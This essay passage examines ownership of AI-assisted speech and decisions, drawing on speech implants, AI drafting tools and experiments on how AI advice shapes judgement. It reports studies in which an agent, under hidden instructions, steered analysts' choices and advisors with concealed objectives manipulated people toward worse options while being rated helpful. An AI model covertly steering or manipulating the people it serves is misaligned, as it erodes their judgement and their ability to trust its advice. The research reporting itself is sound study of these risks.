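Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor*, describe a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. It works in five steps:

1. The man tries to say a sentence, and 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements record the activity.
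2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which of the 39 speech sounds of American English he is attempting.
3. A language model, which captures how likely words are to follow one another, finds the most probable words, and a screen shows them as he goes.
4. When he stops, the software decodes the whole sentence again, and a large language model re-ranks the candidates. With the newer of two decoders, this step took a median of 1.8 seconds.
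5. He can correct the text, usually by looking at buttons on the screen. He then rates its accuracy and can have the computer read it aloud in a voice modelled on the one he had before his illness.

If the signal fits "pear" and "bear" equally well, the language model picks the word that better suits the sentence, much as people do when listening in a noisy room. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin implant decoded 61.5% of characters correctly from the brain signal alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. But a language model favours what people usually say, so it is more likely to be wrong when someone says something unusual.

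Its mistakes can also be hard to spot because they tend to be fluent. The man rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a listener could not have known which words were wrong.

Earlier implants reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. The man in Card and colleagues' study averaged 56 words a minute over 183,060 sentences. By his own strict ratings, 53.3% of the sentences were exactly right without correction, and he corrected another 12.9%. A further 26.1% were mostly correct, which for him meant at least about two thirds of the words were right. He had no correction tool for the first 227 days after surgery, which explains some of the errors he left in. He probably also decided quite often that a nearly correct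 sentence was good enough, as people do when they talk.

### Correcting words and writing them

This man had already tried to say particular words, so he could check the text against them. When an AI drafts a reply for someone to select, that person may not have had a sentence in mind to compare it with. They can then only ask whether they agree with the draft, as Ana does with her grant.

Some devices both decode the wearer's words and add to them. In *Wearable intelligent throat enables natural speech in stroke patients with dysarthria*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a choker that senses throat vibrations when someone silently mouths words. One AI agent corrects decoding errors, and another can expand a short phrase into a fuller sentence using the time, the weather and the wearer's emotional state, which the system estimates from the pulse. Wearers choose between the plain and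 expanded versions by nodding twice. The five stroke patients in the study were 55% more satisfied with the expanded sentences, and the core meaning stayed the same.

But tone matters too, and the system told neutral, relieved and frustrated states apart with 83.2% accuracy. About one reading in six was wrong, so an expanded sentence could express annoyance that the patient didn't feel. The voice also began about a second after the patient finished, which left little time to check the new wording.

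Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, relied on AI for more of the content. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and the implant lets him control a computer cursor. CIO Tech Outlook's *Third Neuralink Patient Communicates Despite Being Nonverbal with ALS* describes a copy of Smith's voice made from old recordings and a Neuralink chat application that runs on Grok 3, a language model from another of Musk's companies. In 2025 Smith chose among replies that the AI had drafted. He also used Grok to draft posts on the social network X. Tangermann, in *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

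That makes Smith answerable for the posts. Whether they are also attributable to him depends on how he chose them, which his readers can't tell. A draft he picked because it made exactly the joke he wanted expresses him better than one he picked because it was at the top of the list.

Ana can list other grants but can't substitute one for the AI's proposal, whereas Smith can ignore the drafts and type his own reply. In a live conversation, though, typing may take so long that the drafts are his only practical options. Fast Feed's *This patient’s Neuralink brain implant gets a boost from generative AI* reports that he was looking for someone to build him a more personal language model. Such a model would probably offer replies he liked better, but he would still have to judge each one, as Ana would with an AI trained on her old grants.

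### Who owns a synthetic sentence?

Oxford ethicists Hannah Maslen and Stephen Rainey argue in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that people often start speaking with only "hazy intentions". Someone may know that she wants to disagree but not which words she will use. A speech implant may then determine wording she had left open, even if its designers meant it only to decode, which makes correcting harder to distinguish from drafting.

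For this reason, Maslen and Rainey don't require a synthetic sentence to match an earlier intention. A match isn't enough either, since an implant might voice a user's intrusive thought word for word, and she could reasonably disown it. On their account, she owns a sentence if she would endorse it after critical reflection, knowing that the device had influenced it. She might endorse it because it fits her lasting values, desires and beliefs. If it doesn't fit them, she must be able to give other reasons, such as having changed her mind.

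This is a form of the endorsement view, but the person doesn't have to actually reflect, as long as they would endorse the words if they did. That suits conversation, where people don't reflect on every sentence. Smith could own a reply he picked in a second, much as people sometimes accept a friend's words as their own by saying, "you took the words out of my mouth".

On its own, the test is too easy to pass. Suppose the chat application answered Smith's messages while he slept, and he would have endorsed every reply. He would own their content, but he wouldn't have told anyone anything. He could object, like the employer in Slater's example whose assistant ordered the right furniture without asking.

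Maslen and Rainey can explain what is missing because they treat control as a separate matter. On their account, a speaker needs to control whether anything is said and how the sentence develops as she says it, and to be able to stop it midway. Smith has none of this control while he is asleep.

Implants that complete a user's sentences raise another problem that is harder to solve. People partly find out what they think by hearing themselves talk, so the added words might suggest an opinion that the user then takes for her own. Something similar seems to have happened with the swapped photographs in the choice blindness experiments. It helps if a user knows that her implant fills gaps, but she often can't tell which words it added.

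Maslen and Rainey also distinguish owning a sentence from being responsible for it. Suppose a woman knows that her implant sometimes voices stray thoughts, but she leaves it on at a funeral and it voices an insult. She may be to blame for leaving it on, but not for the particular insult.

### AI copilots for movement

Maslen and Rainey think that for most movements, people care more about reaching the goal than about how they get there. Someone in a brain-controlled wheelchair may be glad if it steers around the furniture by itself.

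Engineers at UCLA tested how much an AI copilot could improve a person's control of a brain-computer interface. They used a cap of electrodes instead of an implant, which avoids surgery but gives a less reliable signal. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. The copilot combined the decoded brain signals with a camera's view of the task, inferred what the person was trying to do and helped guide the movement. The figures below come from UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) and a review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

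| Task | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to targets, participants without paralysis | Their own baseline | 2.1 times the rate of hits |
| Moving a cursor to targets, paralysed participant | His own baseline | 3.9 times the rate of hits |
| Moving four blocks with a robotic arm, paralysed participant | Could not finish | 93% success, taking about six and a half minutes |

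The paralysed man should still be credited with moving the blocks, even though an AI steadied the arm. But the researchers had told the participants where to put the blocks, so we can learn little from the experiment about goals that people choose for themselves. Suppose a user reaches for a glass of wine, but the copilot steers the arm to the water beside it because he usually drinks water. Even if the movement is smooth and accurate, the AI has chosen the goal as well as the path.

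### Can a veto keep up?

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017), in *Help, hope, and hype*, proposed that any semi-autonomous device controlled by the brain should include a veto. They suggested that a user who failed to use it could be liable for an injury, like a driver who failed to brake. But they thought some uses might be negligent even with a veto, such as picking up a baby with a robot that is hard to control. They also noted that the safety of such devices depends on how reliable the veto signal is.

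Some vetoes work quite well. In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, participants controlled a motorised brace that closes the hand. When they used brain signals alone, the brace exceeded the safety limit on unintended movement in about 46% of tests. Adding a veto based on eye movements reduced this to about 10%.

Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, measured how long people take to veto a movement. Eight healthy people and four people with paralysis in all four limbs controlled two hand braces shown on a screen. They could stop a closing hand with a quick sideways glance. Stopping took 0.92 seconds on average for the healthy group and 0.78 seconds for the paralysed group, while a hand took two seconds to close. One paralysed participant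 sometimes needed more than two seconds, by which time a real hand would have closed. The participants stopped when told to, so these times don't include the time needed to notice that something had gone wrong.

Speech leaves less time for a veto. At 56 words a minute, a new word comes about every 1.1 seconds, so a veto as fast as those glances would let most of a word through. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, about two words would get out. The user also can't object to a wrong word until she hears it, and by then her listener has heard it too, so a veto can't undo an insult the way a brace can reopen a hand.

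The man in Card and colleagues' study avoids this problem because the computer reads a sentence aloud only when he asks it to, but this slows his speech. For sentences of 20 words or more, the final decoding alone took a median of 5.2 seconds with the newer decoder. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* also notes that "go" and "veto" commands can delay speech.

*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes another kind of implant, which turns brain activity directly into a voice without first producing a draft. According to *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, the delay is under 10 milliseconds, so the user can hear himself and adjust as he speaks. He has almost no time to veto a sound, but the AI also has less opportunity to choose his words, because software that must produce a sound within 10 milliseconds can't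 wait for the rest of the sentence to work out which word fits. The danger is greater with a device that predicts a lot and also speaks without waiting for approval.

For that kind of device, a veto isn't enough to make the words the user's own. She can stop a sentence that is going wrong, but she also needs a quick way to say what she meant. In most conversations a correction is enough, and people who use their own voices correct themselves all the time. Important decisions may need stricter checks, as Maslen and Rainey accept. If she is consenting to surgery, for example, a doctor could read the sentence back and wait for a separate yes.

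### When the alternative is silence

Every extra check takes time, and people who can't speak often have too little of it. Before his implant, the man in Card and colleagues' study managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, and 6.8 through people who had learned to interpret his speech. At those rates, a twenty-word joke takes about three minutes. With the implant it takes about twenty seconds, and he has kept a full-time job. Tang and colleagues' patients tired even when they mouthed short phrases, so they might not have managed a longer sentence of their own.

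Saying too little, or saying it too late, can also misrepresent a person. If a man answers every question with one word, or answers after everyone has moved on, his friends may think he is bored or has no opinion. A draft close to what he thinks may express more of him than silence would. It would also be unfair to require him to compose all his own words when other people send birthday cards with printed verses.

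This is a good reason to offer drafts, but it doesn't make every draft he selects equally his own. A bad alternative can push Smith towards a reply he doesn't quite mean, just as it can push Ana towards approving the grant. He would have more say if he could first tell the AI the point of his reply. If a friend invites him to watch a match and he types "no, tired", the refusal is still his even if the AI turns it into a warm, funny message.

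## How much judgement do people exercise when they approve?

Ana can make the grant her own only if she judges the draft, and the foundation's records won't show whether she did. A trustee who approves 38 of 40 drafts may have read them all carefully and found two bad ones, or she may have rushed through the queue and rejected two by mistake.

Researchers can learn more by changing what the AI recommends while keeping the evidence the same. If Ana, reading the same files, would choose the clinic when the AI favours the clinic and the school when it favours the school, then the AI's preference largely determines her choice. Three researchers at Anthropic used this method in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

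### A coin flip behind the advice

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describe a randomised trial with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused what. Each spent about an hour on a task with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative offered its members a subsidised advice service, and its board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

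The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend a policy. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two main options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels and adjust for differences between farms |
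| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

A good analyst could defend either option in each row. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

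For each decision by each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts guessed that these instructions existed.

If the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have matched its preference about half the time, because a coin flip had set that preference. On the four analytical decisions, they matched it 86% of the time. So on average, 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other one, a gap of 72 percentage points. Unless some analysts picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of these decisions would have gone the other way if the coin had landed on its other side.

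Already having an opinion gave analysts only limited protection from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with an analyst's existing position, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), reports that the agent's influence did not reliably vary with people's research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI.

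The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a policy when the agent preferred it, but a trial this small would show a gap that large about 7% of the time even if the agent's preference had no effect. The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, though the evidence for that is even weaker.

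The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier steps. Knowing only the four coin flips behind the analytical decisions, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common answer. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is plausible, though, because an analyst who has accepted the agent's measure, comparison and weighting may only need to read off the answer.

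An AI can influence a choice much as the writer of a menu does, but earlier, by persuading someone how to judge the options before any are listed. For example, Ana might freely choose the grant that treats the most patients per dollar from a list of five, after an AI has persuaded her to compare grants that way.

### Persuaded, or going along?

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. Many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. In 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

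Herdağdelen and his colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. An analyst is persuaded if the agent convinces her that yield per hectare is the better measure. She goes along if she uses it because the agent suggested it and she would rather get on with the work. The difference matters a good deal for ownership, because a persuaded analyst acts on her own judgement, even if she has only just formed it, whereas one who goes along may have no judgement about the measure.

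When the researchers later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. (The other 77% figure is a share of decisions.) The agent may have persuaded them, but analysts who had merely gone along with it could also have reused its arguments when asked for a reason. The switching is better evidence of persuasion because those analysts already had an opinion, though some may have switched simply because they assumed that the agent knew more than they did.

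A later task could distinguish the analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who went along with it. If the same analysts assessed another programme a month later without the agent, the persuaded ones would tend to use the same measure again, while the others would have no particular reason to. The foundation could learn something similar about Ana by watching how she judges an application that arrives without an AI draft.

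Persuasion doesn't remove every doubt, because most of the persuaded analysts would presumably have been persuaded of the opposite if the coin had landed differently. One reply is that people often get their opinions this way. A student may favour a statistical method because her first teacher did, and it is still her opinion. That seems right when she sees reasons for the method that she could weigh against other reasons.

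Some of the decisions also involved values that the analysts might already have held. Weighting every farm equally, for example, makes a smallholder count as much as a large estate. An analyst who cares about smallholders has a reason to choose that option, and if she chooses the other because the agent proposed it first, her decision doesn't reflect what she cares about. An analyst with no view about smallholders loses less by following the agent, but the board might reasonably want to know that nobody on its side had considered the question.

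### What the analysts said afterwards

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their justifications, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, unlike the people in the choice blindness experiments, who defended photographs they had turned down. But their accounts mostly left out where their reasons had come from. This omission is weaker evidence of self-deception than it first appears. If a colleague asks a statistician why she weighted farms equally, she will normally give a statistical reason without adding that she heard it from someone else that morning. Some analysts may have known that the agent had influenced them and thought this irrelevant to the question.

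Earlier research gives more direct evidence that experts deny being influenced. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups about equally. The students admitted it, but the estate agents largely said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

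Turner concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The same goes for Ana, who might sincerely tell the board that she made up her own mind even if she had followed the AI at every step.

### How far the result extends

The agent had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary AI system would not have. The researchers also ran the agent without those instructions, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So AI systems can have strong preferences on questions like these without anyone telling them to, although an unmodified agent might argue less persistently.

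In the laboratory, coin flips gave different analysts different advice, but an unmodified agent would give most of them the same advice. If a hundred foundations used one AI to decide how to compare clinics, a hundred trustees might agree on patients treated per dollar as the measure, and outsiders could mistake this for a hundred independent judgements. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

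Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. Serious errors in method or code affected 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for analysts using the agent. These figures suggest that the agent made the work better and faster. But eleven is a small group, and another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that these analysts chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or in how they liked to work.

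Neither option was an error in any of the decisions, so an agent can improve an analysis while taking over the judgement in it. Ana's AI could catch a mistake in the clinic's budget and still decide what the foundation values. A reviewer who checked the draft only for mistakes would find nothing wrong.

The trial used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third of them had worked in analysis for two years or less. Someone with twenty years' experience advising farmers might have followed the agent less often. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which weakens the usual protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. Such a choice could not explain a gap of 72 points, but it could more easily have affected the less certain results.

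### When one answer is worse

Following the agent in that trial was never clearly a mistake. In other experiments, people received advice that was biased or worse than the alternatives, so good judgement should have led them to reject it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job applicants to interview. The white and non-white applicants were equally qualified. Participants chose both groups at similar rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, and when the bias was severe they followed the AI up to about 90% of the time. Participants could therefore choose fairly on their own, but many didn't when the AI was biased. However, this was an online study with imaginary applicants, and a manager who has to work with the new recruit may consider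 the applicants more carefully.

An AI can also steer people while they feel it is helping them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Each rated four options in an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, then consulted one of three AI advisors and rated the options again. One option was best by design. Two of the advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and one of those two also used established influence tactics.

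The two misaligned advisors raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by a factor of about five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Because these advisors were trying to make people choose badly, this trial is closer than the coin-flip trial to the manipulation that worried Pereboom and Dworkin. Users' satisfaction gave little sign of that aim, since between 76% and 87% of participants still called the advisors helpful.

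### A lower bar for evidence

AI advice can change how people judge even when it doesn't change how often they are right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measures this using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes.

Suppose half of the drafts Ana receives are good. Let *H* be the share of good drafts she approves and *F* the share of bad drafts she approves. The theory converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, written *Z*, and combines them in two ways:

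- Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- Threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Working alone, Ana might approve 50% of good drafts and 16% of bad ones. *Z* is 0 for the first rate and about −1 for the second, so her sensitivity is 1 and her threshold is 0.5. With an AI recommending grants, she might approve 84% of good drafts and 50% of bad ones. Her sensitivity is still 1, but her threshold has fallen to −0.5. She is right 67% of the time in both cases, but most of her mistakes are now funding bad clinics instead of turning away good ones.

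Benk and Miller tested for a shift of this kind with 290 people. In each of 20 trials, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. The puzzles contained misleading words, and the AI's answers, which the researchers had generated in advance, were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. The other four had help of different kinds:

| What the AI provided | Change in threshold compared with no AI |
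|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation, an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09, which could be chance |

The groups did not clearly differ in overall accuracy, but all three that received recommendations accepted themes on less evidence than the group without AI. Adding explanations or tools for exploring alternatives to the recommendations didn't prevent this. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they needed just as much evidence to accept one.

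The participants were members of the public, so professionals working in their own field might respond differently. The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is also less certain than it may appear from the table. A change of −0.09 isn't far from −0.19, and finding no clear difference from the group without AI doesn't show that the two were equal. Participants also took longer when the recommendation was left out, at about 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 when they received only a recommendation.

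A lower threshold isn't always worse, either. Participants without AI were strict, so they missed many real themes. If Ana is too cautious, a recommendation might push her towards a better balance. But the right threshold depends on whether she thinks it's worse to fund a bad clinic or to turn away a good one, which is a value judgement. If the AI's recommendations lower her threshold without her noticing, they have changed how she weighs the two mistakes, even though she still examines every draft and is right as often as before.

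This supports Buijsman and his colleagues' proposal that people should do some of the work before they see the AI's output. KIberblick similarly advises people to write down which way they lean before they prompt an agent, and to ask it for the best argument on the other side. The coin-flip trial didn't test this advice, but it gives some idea of how well it might work. Analysts who had taken a side against the agent kept it 40% of the time, while analysts overall ended up on the opposite side to the agent only 14% of the time. Those who spoke up early may already have been surer, so writing down a view could help less than the gap between these figures suggests.

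### People who do check

Some people check AI proposals carefully. Bono (2025) describes a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. They also spent 53% more of their time on malicious emails, and when the agent flagged an email as malicious, they didn't tend to accept its verdict without checking.

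Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, but the result is plausible because an analyst can open the email and see where the link leads. Unlike the farming analysts, who had to decide what productivity meant, she doesn't have to decide what phishing ought to mean. The finding about rubber-stamping also covers only the emails that the agent classified as malicious, so an analyst could scrutinise all of those and still be too trusting when the agent classified an email as safe.

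*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. If reviewers had stopped exercising judgement, one would expect more bad changes to get through and a larger share to be reversed.

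This is evidence against the idea that people who face more AI work approve it without checking, but it is a limited measure of judgement. The AI may have written good code, in which case careless reviewers would have had the same record as careful ones. Developers also reverse a change only when somebody notices a serious enough problem, so they would rarely reverse a sensible design just because the reviewer never compared it with another sensible one. And if the number of changes doubled while the share reversed stayed the same, the number of reversals doubled too.

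People differ in how much they check, even with the same tool. In Ma and colleagues' *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with different amounts of data-science experience took a real company's hiring test with an AI agent's help while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less.

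Expertise therefore seems to help people find errors, both in the word puzzles and in the hiring test that Ma and colleagues used. There is less evidence that it helps people notice they could have chosen differently when nothing is wrong. Ana's years as a trustee may help her spot a clinic with bad accounts, but they may not make her more likely to ask why the AI compared only clinics.

### When approved work feels like one's own

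*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler and colleagues) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, from before AI agents were common. The effect is people's tendency not to credit an AI publicly for its text, even though they don't feel they wrote it themselves. The more influence participants had over a text, the more they felt they owned it. They were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed was human than an AI.

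Wei and colleagues' survey, in which people disowned work that they had merely approved, is consistent with this. One respondent said that "ownership comes from owning the decisions made during the processing of the information". Another, who had used AI to build software, didn't consider it their own work because they didn't understand much of the code. They felt no responsibility for it and expected to be annoyed if it ever needed fixing.

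The coin-flip trial seems to contradict this. The agent settled most of the analysis, yet more than half of the analysts felt the recommendation was mainly theirs. The results differ partly because the two groups answered different questions. Wei and colleagues asked everyone for one task they owned and one they didn't, so their survey can suggest what makes people disown work, but not how often they do. The trial asked everyone about the same piece of work, and 48% did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

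The tasks that people disowned also tended to be ones they cared little about, such as routine emails and formatting. Some people may merely approve work because it never mattered to them, and that indifference, rather than the approving, would explain why it felt foreign. The analysts, by contrast, had a professional problem to solve and a report to submit under their own names.

More importantly, the analysts didn't feel that they were merely approving proposals. They gave the instructions, read the results and wrote up the conclusions, which is the kind of leading role that made survey respondents feel ownership. They accepted the agent's preferences during a conversation they were running, and they never saw a screen for approving "yield per hectare". Both results make sense if felt ownership depends on who seems to be in charge of the work, and perhaps much less on who decided what it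 would contain.

The two groups probably also had different reasons for not mentioning the AI. The people in the ghostwriter studies didn't feel like the authors and kept quiet about the AI anyway. Many of the analysts seem to have felt that the result was theirs, so they may have seen nothing to disclose.

Ana's feelings could therefore mislead her in either direction. She might spend a week testing the clinic's draft, approve it for her own reasons, and still feel that she had only signed a form. Or she might spend a pleasant hour planning a grant with the AI and feel that it was all her idea, although the AI had proposed the measure, the clinic and the sum. For better evidence, the board could give two trustees the same files and have the AI argue for a different grant to each, telling them so in advance. If each trustee came back convinced by the grant she had heard about, their choices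 would be better evidence of the AI's persuasiveness than of their own priorities.

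## Does it matter whether the proposal can be changed?

Even if Ana judges every draft carefully, she can act on her judgement only in the ways the software allows. If she thinks the clinic should get $50,000, she needs the right to amend the draft in order to give it that sum. A model from the 1970s shows how much that right can matter.

### How the AI gets $80,000

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes in which an agenda setter, such as a school authority, proposes a budget that the public can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter can't influence, such as zero or the previous year's budget. The setter knows what the voters want and proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will accept.

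In Ana's case there is one voter, and the AI is the setter. Assume that it leans towards larger grants, perhaps because its designers trained it to maximise the number of patients treated. Assume also that Ana dislikes a grant that is too large exactly as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Her satisfaction with a grant of *x* dollars is then

U(x) = −|x − 50,000|

If she rejects the draft, the clinic gets $20,000, which is $30,000 less than she wants. A grant of $80,000 is $30,000 more than she wants, so she finds it no worse. In the model, voters approve a proposal when they are indifferent, so the AI proposes $80,000 and she approves it. If she could amend the draft, she would change the figure to $50,000.

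For any fallback *q* below her ideal *m*, the most she will accept is 2*m* − *q*:

| If Ana rejects, the clinic gets | Most she will accept | What she would choose with an amendment right |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Her veto does protect her, since without it the AI could give the clinic $200,000. But it protects her less as the fallback gets worse. If the fallback is $0, she ends up with a grant twice as large as she wants, even though her right to say no and her opinion of the clinic are the same.

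Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will accept, although its condition has no bearing on how grand the new one should be. If it is bad enough, they approve a replacement so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan then before the US Congress to review government programmes from a base of zero. Legislators who can't let an important programme lose all its money may approve whatever its agency requests.

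The size of the grant in the model depends on Ana's values, since the AI would get only $70,000 if her ideal were $45,000. But it depends on them in the wrong way, because the AI uses what she wants to work out how much she will put up with. So a decision doesn't express a person's values, or become their own, just because they would have decided differently with different values.

### When a veto would do

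The result rests on the strong assumptions that there is a single vote, nobody bargains, and everyone knows what everyone else wants. Ana's preferences don't have to be symmetrical, because Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has a favourite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it. If she minded overspending twice as much as underspending, the AI could get no more than $65,000.

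The setter may also have its own preferred amount. If $60,000 is best by the AI's standard, it will propose $60,000, since Ana will accept that too. If $50,000 is best by that standard, a right to amend the proposal makes no difference to the sum. An AI that doesn't know Ana's limit has to propose well below it or risk rejection, though forty of her past decisions might give it a fair estimate.

Over several years, Ana could use her veto to get something closer to what she wants. She loses nothing by refusing $80,000, because she likes the $20,000 fallback just as much. If she refused every grant above $50,000, a system that adapts to rejections might start proposing $50,000. But she would also have to refuse $60,000, which she prefers to the fallback, and the clinic would have to manage on $20,000 in the meantime.

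Having the whole board review the proposal on screen might not help. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, though the limits of that range were still unknown. Romer and Rosenthal's paper is also theoretical and only proposes a test. In Oregon, the fallback for a school budget depended on the district's finances in 1916, so Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low fallback would now spend more, other things being equal.

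### Stopping, choosing and working together

An amendment right lets Ana correct a finished draft, but she could also take part while the AI is still working. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish these arrangements using computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a machine can solve. They start from the "oracle machine", which can pause, send a question to an outside source, here a person, and use the answer. A question counts as real only if the answer can change which outcomes remain possible, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an outcome.

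| Arrangement | Real questions | Example of a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer is the outcome | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit set in advance | The planner asks about the trip, does some work, and asks more questions that depend on the answers |

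In trivial monitoring, the person can only accept the machine's work unchanged or reject it. In an endpoint action, the person produces the final result from what the machine has prepared. In an involved interaction, the person and the machine take turns working on the task.

Involved interaction lets a person's answer change the remaining work. A driver who says she wants to visit her brother might get advice to take the train or to go nearer his birthday, neither of which would appear in a list of driving routes. If Ana could tell the AI early on that she cares about people without insurance, it might search for other clinics, ask whether the foundation can commit money for two years, and propose a grant that neither of them had in mind at the start.

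The right to amend a proposal doesn't give her this by itself. If she changes $80,000 to $50,000 and the money goes out, her change is an endpoint action, because the AI does nothing further with it. She could replace the clinic with the school, but she would have to research and write that grant herself.

A questionnaire would also add less than it seems to. Chiodo and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (just over a million) finished options. Nobody could read such a list, so the questions are far more practical, but they leave no room to follow up on anything Ana says.

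Her present arrangement is hard to classify. She can only accept or reject one draft, which looks like trivial monitoring. But rejecting it sends the clinic $20,000, so one could also say she is choosing from a menu of two. Judging by Romer and Rosenthal's model, the label matters less than what happens if she rejects the draft, because a menu of two gives her little control if one option is terrible.

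Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential to give people agency and keep systems safe. Their argument is theoretical, and they accept that many small exchanges may hardly change the result. The analysts in the farming trial could question the agent or change the analysis at any point, but usually ended up with its preferred option. Long exchanges also make it harder to work out whose contribution led to a mistake. If Ana only signs a finished draft, her part is easy to identify, but after she and the AI have exchanged forty messages, it may not be.

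### Authority without information

The analysts had the right to overrule the agent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers one explanation of why people with that right may not use it. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can have formal authority while a better-informed subordinate has real authority.

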